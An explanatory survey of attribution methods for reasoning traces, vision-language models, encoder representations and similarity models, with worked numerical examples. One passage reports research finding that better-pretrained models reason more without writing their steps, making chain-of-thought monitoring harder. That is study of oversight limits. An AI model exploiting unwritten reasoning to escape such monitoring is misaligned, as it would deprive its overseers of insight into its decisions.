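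Small differences in scoring rules can reverse such comparisons. In one task, the model follows a short chain of variable assignments through a long text, and an explanation method is scored by the share of relevant tokens it ranks in the top 10%. Pan and colleagues report 70% for FlashTrace and 14% for an older method, Information Flow Routes (IFR). Liang and colleagues, who measured recovery within the body of the passage, report 72% for FlashTrace and 81% for IFR on the same task.

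### When part of the evidence is a picture

Vision-language models cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token, so an attribution method can rank patches and words together. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that words tend to outrank patches. When a model correctly counted two dogs, neither IFR nor FlashTrace had any image patches among its ten highest-scored tokens.

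Indirect influence also matters here. In another example, the key evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

Their method, VTRACE, adds up the paths with essentially the same matrix formula as CAGE, but weights them by length and doesn't make the rows sum to 1. It then adjusts the balance between image and text with a Shapley calculation for two players. Suppose masking the image lowers the response's log-probability by 3, masking the text lowers it by 4, and masking both lowers it by 9. Then

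image: ½ × (3 + 9 − 4) = 4

text: ½ × (4 + 9 − 3) = 5

so VTRACE rescales the patches' scores until they make up 4/9 of the total.

Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE improved on the best earlier methods by 7% on insertion and 18% on deletion when image patches and words were ranked together. Most of this gain seems to come from the indirect paths, since removing them lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470. Removing the rebalancing lowered it only to 0.602, so correcting the crowding-out of image patches made little difference to these tests, even though the crowding-out is easy to see in a heatmap.

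### Which step changed the answer?

The reasoning steps can also be scored. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients to segments of long mathematical solutions and found that 30–40% of the segments held 80% of the total absolute score. The measure of a segment's strength ignores the signs of its scores, because a segment that makes the right answer less likely may be a mistake the model had to work through before correcting itself. Training models on only the important segments raised accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened their outputs by up to 18%, compared with training on the full solutions.

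Xu, Pan and colleagues, in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, used maps of influence between reasoning steps to look for failures. In one recurring pattern, a network's early layers concentrated on the current step and barely used earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues point out that removing one segment at a time underestimates the influence of early steps, since the later text already contains their results. Integrated Gradients similarly leaves out the effect of early segments on what the model writes later, because it treats every written segment as a separate input.

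Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by letting the model write the rest again. For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations that follow it and 100 that start just before it, then compare the final answers. A continuation that starts just before the sentence may simply restate it in other words, so they keep only those whose first sentence has a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time after the sentence but 40% of the time after a different one, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is

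0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75

Researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which led to 419,430 and the correct answer of 19 bits. When the researchers resampled the reasoning, accuracy rose sharply at that sentence. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, did not detect the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

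Across the problems, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. The calculations may still have been necessary, but once the reasoning included a plan to convert the number, the model would probably have done the same arithmetic in most continuations, so resampling one line of it changed little. An attribution graph could still give that line a high score, because the written answer relies on it.

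Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences while the text stayed the same. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects, but it is still too low for one method to replace the other.

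Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The average response had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens for one response. The ten problems were also ones the model could easily get right or wrong, and single sentences may matter less on problems that a model nearly always solves.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

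All these methods treat the written sentences as the steps of the reasoning, but a model also computes inside its layers and may reach an answer without writing anything. If resampling the sentences never changes the final answer, the model may have reached that answer before it began to write, or every version of the written reasoning may lead to it. Neither resampling nor an attribution graph shows what the unwritten computation was.

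Better pretraining seems to increase a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models are better at this when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also improve the ability. They conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, but acknowledge that the ability to reason without writing is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all frontier laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

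CAGE has fewer paths to follow when a model writes fewer steps. Walker and Ewetz note that when the model writes only one sentence, CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution.

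## Which parts of an input determine its representation?

An encoder outputs a vector whose coordinates have no names, like the vectors a language model uses for reasoning it doesn't write out. If an encoder turns a chest X-ray into 512 numbers, someone may still want to know which regions of the image those numbers depend on.

### Comparing a representation with the original

Crabbé and van der Schaar reduce the vector to one number by measuring how well the representation of a changed input still matches the original one. Write f for the encoder, x for the input under study and x̃ for a changed version of it. Their explanation target is the inner product

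g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) × fⱼ(x̃)

where f(x) stays fixed while x̃ changes. They call the resulting scores label-free feature importance, because the method doesn't need a named class.

Take a small encoder f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₁ + x₂), with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The representation is (1, 2), so the target is

g(x̃) = 1 × x̃₁ + 2 × (x̃₁ + x̃₂) = 3x̃₁ + 2x̃₂

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores sum to 5, the squared length of the representation (1² + 2²). In general, Integrated Gradients scores for this target sum to ‖f(x)‖² − ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩, where x′ is the baseline. The second term is zero in this example.

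For any method that satisfies additivity, explaining each coordinate separately and summing the scores, weighted by the coordinates' values, gives the same result. The first coordinate has value 1 and scores (1, 0), and the second has value 2 and scores (1, 1), so the weighted sum is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2). With 512 coordinates, explaining the inner product therefore takes one run of the method instead of 512.

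Rotating the representation space also leaves the scores unchanged, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their inner product. For example, rotating the small encoder's output by 90 degrees gives (−x₁ − x₂, x₁), and the target is still 3x̃₁ + 2x̃₂. If the target were a plain sum of the coordinates, the same rotation would change the scores from 2 and 1 to 0 and −1.

The inner product is a poor target for plain gradients, however. At x̃ = x, its derivatives equal those of ½‖f(x)‖², so a pixel's score reflects only how it changes the vector's length. A pixel that changes only the vector's direction scores zero, even though models such as CLIP compare vectors only by direction. With cosine similarity, all the derivatives are zero, because a vector's similarity to itself is already at its maximum of 1. Integrated Gradients and masking methods largely avoid these problems because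 they also evaluate the target at inputs far from x.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeats and small photographs. Replacing the highest-scored features with baseline values moved the representation much further than replacing random ones, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three. When they removed high-scored pixels from the digit images and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, its error rose more than when they removed random pixels. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary deletion test provides, because the new autoencoder had trained on images with missing pixels.

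They then compared digit encoders trained for four tasks: reconstructing an image, removing noise, filling in missing pixels and naming the digit. The heatmaps from different tasks had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.44. The heatmaps from the classifier, the only encoder trained with labels, differed from the others about as much as the others differed from each other. Two encoders trained for the same task from different random starts would also disagree somewhat, so the tasks may not account for all of the difference.

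### Combining a heatmap for every coordinate

*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) computes a heatmap for each coordinate of the representation and combines the heatmaps by taking their mean, mean absolute value or variance. *MEDALLION* (2026), a method mainly for low-dimensional maps of data, similarly sums absolute scores.

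Each of these rules has a drawback. Positive and negative scores can cancel in a mean. Summing absolute values prevents this, but the result depends on the choice of axes. In the small encoder, the absolute scores add up to 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both totals are √2. The variance gives sparser heatmaps, which Bertolini and colleagues consider an advantage, but it gives x₁ a score of zero because x₁ affects both coordinates equally. The length of each feature's score vector, √2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, avoids all three problems but lacks completeness.

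Absolute values are still useful for finding what an encoder ignores, as Bertolini and colleagues suggest. They are zero only if the feature scores zero on every coordinate, and rotation cannot change that.

There would be more reason to draw a separate heatmap for each coordinate if each had its own meaning. Some autoencoders are trained to be disentangled, meaning that each coordinate should follow one property of the image, such as an object's position or size. Bertolini and colleagues expect the heatmaps of independent coordinates to overlap little on the whole, though they accept that some pairs will overlap. They score representations by how much the heatmaps vary.

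Crabbé and van der Schaar's results count against this expectation. They trained 120 such autoencoders on each of two datasets, at three strengths of disentanglement, and measured the overlap between different coordinates' heatmaps by how strongly they correlated. Stronger disentanglement went with slightly less overlap for handwritten digits (a rank correlation of −0.15), but with more overlap for dSprites, a set of simple shapes (+0.43). The dSprites model with the least overlap used the weakest setting.

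This is probably because different properties can depend on the same pixels. A network can find both the position and the size of a square from its edges, so the heatmaps for a position coordinate and a size coordinate both highlight the edges. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that combining the heatmaps loses no interpretable information about individual coordinates. I think this goes too far, since their experiment shows only that the heatmaps don't reveal what the coordinates mean. A coordinate may still track size reliably, which someone could discover by changing the square's size and watching the coordinate.

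### Masking the image

*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) adapts the random-masking method RISE to representations. Its target is the cosine similarity between the representations of the masked input and the original. A pixel's score is the sum of the similarities for the masks that leave it visible, divided by the total number of masks.

For the small encoder, suppose each mask keeps each feature with a probability of one half. The four possible masks are then equally likely:

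| Features kept | Representation | Similarity to (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 2) | 1 |
| x₁ only | (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 0.89 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | counted as 0 |

The score of x₁ is (1 + 0.95)/4 ≈ 0.49 and that of x₂ is (1 + 0.89)/4 ≈ 0.47. RELAX ranks them in the same order as the inner product did, but their scores are much closer because cosine similarity does not measure the large change in length.

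Random error matters when scores are this close. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks per image, which by their formula keeps a pixel's error below 0.03 with 99% probability. They state a bound of 0.01, but that would require about 26,500 masks. The formula covers the worst case, so the errors are probably smaller in practice.

Each test of RELAX used 1,000 photographs. With a SimCLR encoder, the brightest pixel of its heatmap fell on an object in 69% of PASCAL VOC photographs, compared with 60% for the best gradient method. The gradient methods were weak baselines because they averaged signed gradients over all the coordinates. RELAX also did better on a test of faithfulness, but that test removed pixels and measured the effect on a separate classifier, AlexNet, which may not rely on the same pixels as the encoder.

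Thirteen people also chose the heatmap they preferred for each of ten images. RELAX and a filtered version of it received 108 of the 130 votes. Some participants said they liked its focus on whole objects, which can make a heatmap easier to read but is little evidence that it accurately shows which parts of the image determined the representation.

RELAX can reveal differences between encoders. In a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, the SimCLR encoder made little use of the background bird, while an encoder trained with labels did use it. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to a system that finds similar CT images of the liver, to see what information the retrieval depends on.

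### Is a pixel certainly important?

RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty, which measures how much the similarities vary over the masks that leave the pixel visible. A variant, U-RELAX, removes pixels with high uncertainty. On the AlexNet test, this raised SimCLR's score from 20.2 to 22.9 but lowered the score of SwAV, another encoder trained without labels, from 21.3 to 18.3.

This uncertainty doesn't shrink as the number of masks grows, because it describes the spread of the similarities, not the accuracy of their average. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, add that a score can vary and still be clearly high. If pixels scoring above 2 count as important, one scoring 5.6 ± 1.2 is certainly important.

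REPEAT therefore runs RELAX ten times and records how often each pixel passes, meaning that it scores above the average for its heatmap. If a pixel passes with probability p, its uncertainty is p(1 − p). This is 0 for a pixel that always or never passes and peaks at 0.25 for one that passes half the time. In practice, however, REPEAT also multiplies each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the heatmap. A pixel that passes all ten times with half the highest score would then have p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, although its importance is not in doubt.

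REPEAT and RELAX were tested on whether their uncertainty can identify unfamiliar images, using a mix of satellite pictures and everyday photographs. On a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, REPEAT scored 1.00 with one encoder and 0.97 with another, while RELAX scored 0.00 with both. The zero means RELAX separated the two groups perfectly but gave the satellite pictures the lower uncertainty, so reversing its scale would have solved this task. The difference between the methods was clearer on a test that compares the uncertainty maps of trained and randomised encoders. The randomised encoder's maps should be more disordered, and this was true only for REPEAT.

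Neural explanation mask methods avoid the thousands of runs that masking needs by training a second network to predict the heatmap. Earlier versions only classified each pixel as important or unimportant. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents Ra-NEM, which also trains the network to rank the pixels. During training, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels and rewards the network when the encoder's output stays close to its output for the full image. Over many repetitions, this maximises the area under the insertion curve.

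The output can be a representation, although Møller and colleagues report experiments on image classification. Ra-NEM did better than its competitors on insertion and deletion tests, but it trains on nearly the same measure, so its results on other tests, such as whether the heatmap stays stable under small changes to the image, are more informative.

### Similar to what?

Lin and colleagues object that similarity to the original representation may mean little to a person. For a photograph of a mountain under clouds, a heatmap based on self-similarity highlighted parts of both the mountain and the clouds, and a viewer could not tell which mattered more or for what purpose. A pixel can also score highly because removing it moves the representation towards a region that corresponds to no meaningful image.

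Their method, contrastive corpus attribution (COCOA), compares the input with other examples instead. The user chooses a corpus, such as pictures of dogs, and a foil, such as pictures of cats or a random selection of images. The explanation target is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

F(x) = (1/|C|) × Σ over c in C of s(x, c) − (1/m) × Σ over v in V of s(x, v)

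Here C is the corpus, V is a foil of m examples, and s is the cosine similarity of two representations. Let u(x) be the representation of x scaled to length one. The target can then be written as

F(x) = u(x) · [ average of u(c) − average of u(v) ]

The term in brackets is a fixed vector that points towards the corpus and away from the foil. COCOA scores measure how much each feature moves the representation in that direction, and don't measure movement at right angles to it.

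Suppose the small encoder represents the corpus as (0, 1) and the foil as (1, 0), so the contrast direction is (−1, 1). If the input's representation is not scaled to length one, the target is −x₁ + (x₁ + x₂) = x₂, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The feature x₁ scored higher for self-similarity, but here its effects cancel because it raises both coordinates equally.

Scaling changes the answer again, because x₁ now lowers COCOA's target. At (1, 1), the target is (2 − 1)/√5 ≈ 0.45. Without x₁, the representation is (0, 1), the same as the corpus, and the target is 1.

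### How well does COCOA do?

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on three encoders. The first was SimCLR, trained on ImageNet photographs. The second was SimSiam, which learns from altered copies of the same image without contrasting different images, and was trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The third was the second-to-last layer of a classifier that labels bone and joint X-rays as normal or abnormal. The corpus contained 100 images from one class, and the foil contained 1,500 random training images. The researchers judged the heatmaps with the insertion test, measuring the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus class.

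These are the average probabilities when the input belonged to the same class as the corpus. Higher is better:

| Encoder and base method | Random order | Self-similarity | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, Integrated Gradients | 0.269 | 0.362 | 0.422 |
| SimCLR, RISE | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.456 |
| SimSiam, Integrated Gradients | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.386 |
| SimSiam, RISE | 0.329 | 0.630 | 0.663 |
| X-ray network, Integrated Gradients | 0.624 | 0.631 | 0.807 |
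| X-ray network, RISE | 0.624 | 0.704 | 0.840 |

COCOA's largest gains are on the X-rays, where self-similarity with Integrated Gradients was hardly better than a random order. The exception is SimSiam with Integrated Gradients, where self-similarity did slightly better on insertion, though COCOA did better on deletion (0.230 against 0.249, where lower is better). When Lin and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the inner product that Crabbé and van der Schaar use, COCOA also did better on insertion (0.379 against 0.343). Most of that change came from a drop in self-similarity's score.

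COCOA's advantage depends on the foil. On the X-rays with RISE, similarity to the corpus alone scored 0.701, no better than self-similarity. Subtracting similarity to the foil raised the score to 0.840, possibly because it removes the effect of the many features that make an image resemble all X-rays, normal or abnormal.

The test favours COCOA, which receives 100 examples of the class whose probability the test measures. COCOA's advantage is even larger when the input belongs to a different class from the examples. For SimSiam with RISE, COCOA scored 0.107 in this setting, compared with 0.070 for a random order and 0.039 for self-similarity. Self-similarity does worse than chance because the pixels that preserve a dog's representation also keep it from looking like a cat. Since self-similarity was not designed to find the catlike parts of a dog, this result shows that COCOA can be used for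 a new task, but does not show that RELAX performs badly at its intended one.

With CLIP, a sentence can serve as the corpus. Lin and colleagues used captions such as "This is a photo of a" followed by an object's name. In a picture of a bicycle and a car, they could highlight either one by changing the caption. In the mountain photograph, contrasting "mountain" with "clouds" highlighted the mountain, and swapping the two captions highlighted the clouds.

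They also used COCOA to study how SimCLR responds to altered images, with the original photograph as the corpus. For a springer spaniel, the heatmap highlighted the dog's face in every version that the classifier labelled correctly. When they rotated the picture by 90 degrees, which SimCLR's training had not included, the classifier labelled the dog a llama and the heatmap highlighted its body. This suggests that the face carries the information needed for the correct label, though a few photographs aren't enough to establish a general rule.

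### The cost of choosing a corpus

Different choices of corpus and foil can give different heatmaps for the same image. A corpus of one example can work well, and Lin and colleagues found little change beyond 20 examples. The average gives each example equal weight, so with a corpus of 90 spaniels and 10 wolves, the heatmap mostly shows similarity to spaniels.

COCOA also can't explain similarity to something the encoder has never learned to recognise. If an encoder can't tell fractured bones from intact ones, COCOA will still produce a heatmap for a corpus of fractures, and the user won't be able to tell from the heatmap that anything is wrong. Lin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and suggest checking first whether the representation contains information about the corpus. One way to check is to see whether a simple classifier trained on the representations can identify fractures.

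Comparing an input with a corpus can also miss features the user didn't think to ask about. Suppose a hospital's name printed in the corner of an X-ray strongly affects its representation. A comparison of pneumonia with healthy lungs will reveal this only if the name moves the vector along the direction that separates the two. Self-similarity may highlight the name even if no one suspected it mattered, so it is better suited to a first look at an unfamiliar encoder. COCOA is the better choice once the user has a specific question.

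### Which training examples shaped the representation?

An explanation can also point to training examples instead of parts of the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar extend two kinds of example importance to encoders. One estimates how much the loss on an input would change if a training example had been left out. An autoencoder's loss also depends on the decoder, so they count only the effect that passes through the encoder's parameters. The method doesn't extend easily to contrastive training, where the loss depends on pairs of examples.

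The second kind compares representations directly. One version finds the training examples whose vectors are nearest to the input's. Another, SimplEx, rebuilds the input's vector as a weighted average of training vectors. If the input has the vector (1, 2) and the training examples have (0, 2), (2, 2) and (5, 0), the weights are ½, ½ and 0. Both versions work with contrastive encoders, and rotating the representation space doesn't change their results.

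In tests, the training examples ranked most important shared the input's class far more often than those ranked least important, and comparing representations usually worked better than estimating changes in the loss. But this test favours methods that select similar examples, and a training image can lie close to the input without having influenced its representation. Removing that image might change nothing. Nearest neighbours therefore show which examples the encoder represents similarly, while estimates based on the loss come closer to showing which examples shaped the encoder.

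Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, offer a way to estimate influence for contrastive training too. Their method, KREPES, replaces the trained network with an approximation that writes each representation as a weighted sum over selected training examples, called landmarks:

f(x) ≈ Σₗ k(xₗ, x) × Aₗ

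Here k uses the network's gradients to measure how similar landmark xₗ is to the input, and Aₗ is a vector of weights. KREPES starts with weights that reflect only these similarities, then takes one calculated step towards minimising the training loss. A landmark's influence is its similarity to the input multiplied by the size of the change in its weights. For example, a landmark with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight change of 2 scores 1, while a more similar landmark, with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight change of 0.5, scores 0.45.

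These scores describe a single step in an approximate model, so they may not match the effect of removing the example and retraining the real network. The method's advantage is that it can handle more than a million training examples.

KREPES can also connect the examples to input features. For tabular data, it checks whether influential landmarks share a feature's value with the input more often than random examples do. On Adult-1M, a large dataset about people and their incomes, Zarvandi and colleagues found that the representation relied on demographic proxies for income, although the encoder had trained without income labels. But agreement on a feature doesn't prove that the encoder uses it. If married people in the data tend to be older, influential landmarks would tend to share the input's marital status even if the encoder relied only on age.

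## Why does a model treat two inputs as similar?

When a search system returns an old chest X-ray as the best match for a new one, it has compared representations of the two images. COCOA and similar methods can show which parts of the new image raised the similarity, but not which parts of the old image those parts matched.

The small encoder from earlier, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₁ + x₂), multiplies its input by the matrix W = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. The inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) have no active feature in common, but their representations, (1, 1) and (0, 1), have a dot product of 1 because both features contribute to the second coordinate.

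Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, point out that for a linear encoder this dot product splits into products of features, one from each input:

⟨Wa, Wb⟩ = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩

Here wᵢ is the i-th column of W, so w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1). Of the four products aᵢbⱼ, only a₁b₂ is nonzero, and its weight ⟨w₁, w₂⟩ is 1. The similarity therefore comes entirely from the pairing of feature 1 of a with feature 2 of b.

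A method that scores single features has to divide this joint effect somehow. Shapley values would give a₁ and b₂ ½ each, which loses little when there is only one pair. But suppose a photograph shows a dog and a car, and its caption mentions both. One model might match each word with the right object, while another crosses them over:

| | Right: "dog" | Right: "car" | Crossed: "dog" | Crossed: "car" |
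|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car patch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every patch and every word has a total of 1 in both models, so single-feature scores can't distinguish the models. Second-order attribution can, because it scores each pair of features.

### Integrated Jacobians

Real encoders are not linear, so their pair scores are harder to compute. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extended Integrated Gradients to models that compare two texts. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) generalised the method to pairs of different encoders, such as CLIP's image and text encoders.

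Write g for the image encoder, h for the text encoder and f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b) for the similarity. The baselines are a black image a′ and a caption b′ made of padding tokens. The derivation starts from four similarities:

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

This subtracts the similarity that remains when either input is blank, then adds back the part that it subtracted twice. Since f is a dot product, the expression factorises into

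[g(a) − g(a′)] · [h(b) − h(b′)]

Each bracket contains the change in one representation, and Integrated Gradients can already divide that change among the features, one coordinate at a time. For coordinate k of the image representation,

gₖ(a) − gₖ(a′) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × Jᵃₖᵢ

where Jᵃₖᵢ is the average derivative of coordinate k with respect to feature i along the straight line from a′ to a. A table of all such derivatives is a Jacobian, hence the name integrated Jacobians. Doing the same for the text and multiplying the two sums gives the score of the pair (i, j):

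Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × [ Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ × Jᵇₖⱼ ] × (bⱼ − b′ⱼ)

These scores sum to the four-term difference, apart from numerical error. In a transformer, each patch or token is a vector with hundreds of entries, so the method adds up the scores over those entries to get one score for each patch and token.

The scores sum to the similarity itself only if the three baseline terms are zero or cancel out. Suppose an image and its caption have a similarity of 0.30, the black image and the caption 0.12, the image and the padding 0.10, and the black image and the padding 0.08. The scores then sum to 0.30 − 0.12 − 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.16, only about half of the similarity. Users can check this by computing the three baseline similarities.

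Möller and Padó's first version removed the terms by subtracting the baseline's representation from every other representation. The baseline then becomes the zero vector, whose dot product with anything is zero. This changes the similarities, so the model needs further training, and it has to use a dot product because a zero vector can't be scaled to length one. Möller and colleagues report that the change lowered their best model's correlation with human similarity ratings by 1.7 points, from 87.6 to 85.9, when similarity was measured by cosine. With the dot product, which is the similarity the exact scores explain, the correlation was only 82.6.

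Later versions leave the model unchanged and accept approximate scores. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reports that these correlate well enough with the exact scores.

### BiLRP

Eberle and colleagues had already built such a table of pairs from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, BiLRP, originally passes relevance backwards from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons in the layer below. A layer with 10,000 neurons has 100 million such pairs, so this is impractical for large networks. However, they proved that ordinary LRP gives the same result if one runs it separately for every coordinate m of each representation and then multiplies the resulting maps:

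Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ LRPₘ(a)ᵢ × LRPₘ(b)ⱼ

In the small example, LRP for the first coordinate gives (1, 0) for a and (0, 0) for b, so their products are all zero. For the second coordinate, it gives (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b, so the only nonzero product is again for the pair a₁ and b₂, which gets a score of 1.

BiLRP needs one backward pass per coordinate for each input, so a pair of sentences with 768-number representations takes 1,536 passes. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, report that this took about two minutes. A system can store a document's maps and reuse them in other pairs. Eberle and colleagues save time on images by first projecting the representation onto 100 random directions. Integrated Jacobians need the same number of passes at every step of the path, although a graphics processor can handle several steps at once.

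Integrated Jacobians with a baseline of zero give exactly the same scores as the plainest form of BiLRP when the network uses rectified linear units and has no bias terms. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, and the derivatives are the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, so averaging them along that line changes nothing. The scores from both methods then sum to the similarity.

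In practice BiLRP usually gives extra weight to positive contributions, because raw derivatives in deep networks are noisy. Eberle and colleagues tested this on a network trained to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. Without the extra weight, BiLRP found most of the matches but also gave negative scores to pairs that didn't matter. A small extra weight of 0.09 removed much of this error, while larger weights made the scores less accurate.

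For transformers, Vasileiou and Eberle treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This helps preserve the total, but BiLRP then leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. Integrated Jacobians include that effect.

### What sentence encoders match

Nobody knows the true pair scores for an ordinary sentence encoder, so Vasileiou and Eberle trained one to count the nouns that two sentences share. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct noun pairs, compared with 0.67 for multiplying the token vectors and 0.62 for the plain form of BiLRP. But the network's counts correlated at only 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, so it sometimes did something other than match nouns, and even a perfect explanation of it would score below 1.

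Another experiment applied BiLRP to 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. In SBERT, an encoder trained to compare sentences, noun pairs and noun-verb pairs contributed most to the similarity scores. BERT had no such training. When its token vectors were averaged, most of the similarity came from matching end-of-sentence markers, which are unrelated to meaning because every sentence has one. BERT's similarity scores correlated at 0.47 with the human ratings, compared with 0.85 for SBERT.

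On pairs of biomedical sentences, SBERT and BERT relied mostly on repeated words such as "cancer" and "leukemia". This works when two sentences say the same thing, but not when they use the same vocabulary to say different things. All the tested models were least accurate on pairs that experts had rated as dissimilar. Negation causes similar errors. Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) found in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* that sentence encoders mostly ignore it. Opitz and colleagues cite an independent test in which most retrieval models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation.

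BiLRP also helped to explain why a multilingual version of BERT did worse when one sentence was in English and the other in German. In these mixed pairs, matches between nouns and between verbs contributed less to the similarity than they did when both sentences were in English. When both sentences were in German, much of the similarity came from matching articles such as "eine", and matches between articles also contributed less in the mixed pairs.

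But a picture of only the few strongest pairs can be misleading. Möller and colleagues sorted the token pairs of 1,000 sentence pairs by absolute score. The top 5% summed to 77% of the similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The spread is this large because large positive and negative scores often nearly cancel. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of all pairs.

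The scores also depend on the layer at which the calculation stops. Explaining a similarity in terms of the original tokens is slow. In the best model, the scores for early layers had not settled after 2,500 steps, while 50 steps were enough for the ninth layer. Researchers therefore usually stop at a late layer, where the vector at a word's position also contains information from the surrounding words. A high score for "coffee" may partly reflect those other words. In one example, "poorly" lowered the similarity at intermediate layers, but this effect was no longer visible at the output, where 95% of all scores were positive.

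Some models avoid attribution by making the matches part of the calculation. ColBERT, a search model that Opitz and colleagues describe, keeps one vector per token. For each query token, it finds the closest token in the document, then adds up the scores of these matches to get the overall similarity. The matches are exact, but they are between late-layer vectors, which have the same problem as the vector for "coffee". ColBERT also has to store many vectors per document instead of one.

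### Does CLIP match words with the right objects?

CLIP is trained on matched images and captions, without labels linking words to image regions. Moeller and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to test whether it learns these links anyway. They took photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, selected the caption word for one of the objects, and found the image patch with the highest score for that word.

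For OpenAI's original CLIP, this patch lay inside the right box for 79% of the objects in the COCO collection, compared with 55% for the best of four other pairwise methods. When the researchers deleted patches in order of their scores, the similarity also fell much faster with integrated Jacobians than with a random order, while the other four methods did about as well as random or worse. When they deleted or inserted words instead, a pairwise version of LIME did almost as well as integrated Jacobians on this model and slightly better on a second one.

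The results were worse for a model with the same architecture trained on LAION, a public collection of web images. The table shows how often the highest-scored patch lay inside the box, before and after further training on captions from the same collection as the test images:

| Model and test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, COCO | 79.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI, Flickr30k | 72.1% | 79.0% |
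| LAION, COCO | 63.3% | 83.2% |
| LAION, Flickr30k | 52.0% | 61.8% |

The extra training used only whole captions, with no boxes, yet it improved the matches between words and regions. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly beyond their original data, despite its size.

The results differed even more between kinds of object. In the LAION model before the extra training, an average of 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box, but only 7% of the score for "snowboard" fell inside the snowboard's. The shares for mobile phones and baseball bats were also low. These objects are small or thin, so when the score spills over by one or two patches, a larger share of it lands outside the box than it would for a sheep. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because extra training improved the results for most classes while the boxes stayed the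 same.

Moeller and colleagues sorted the worst cases, where less than 20% of the positive score fell inside the box, into five groups. About half were scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. If nearly every photograph of a baseball bat also shows a player and a field, training does little to teach the model which of them is the bat. The other four groups were all fairly small. In these, the score extended past the edge of the box, something covered part of the object, the scene was unusual, or, in the clearest kind of error, the model mistook one object for another.

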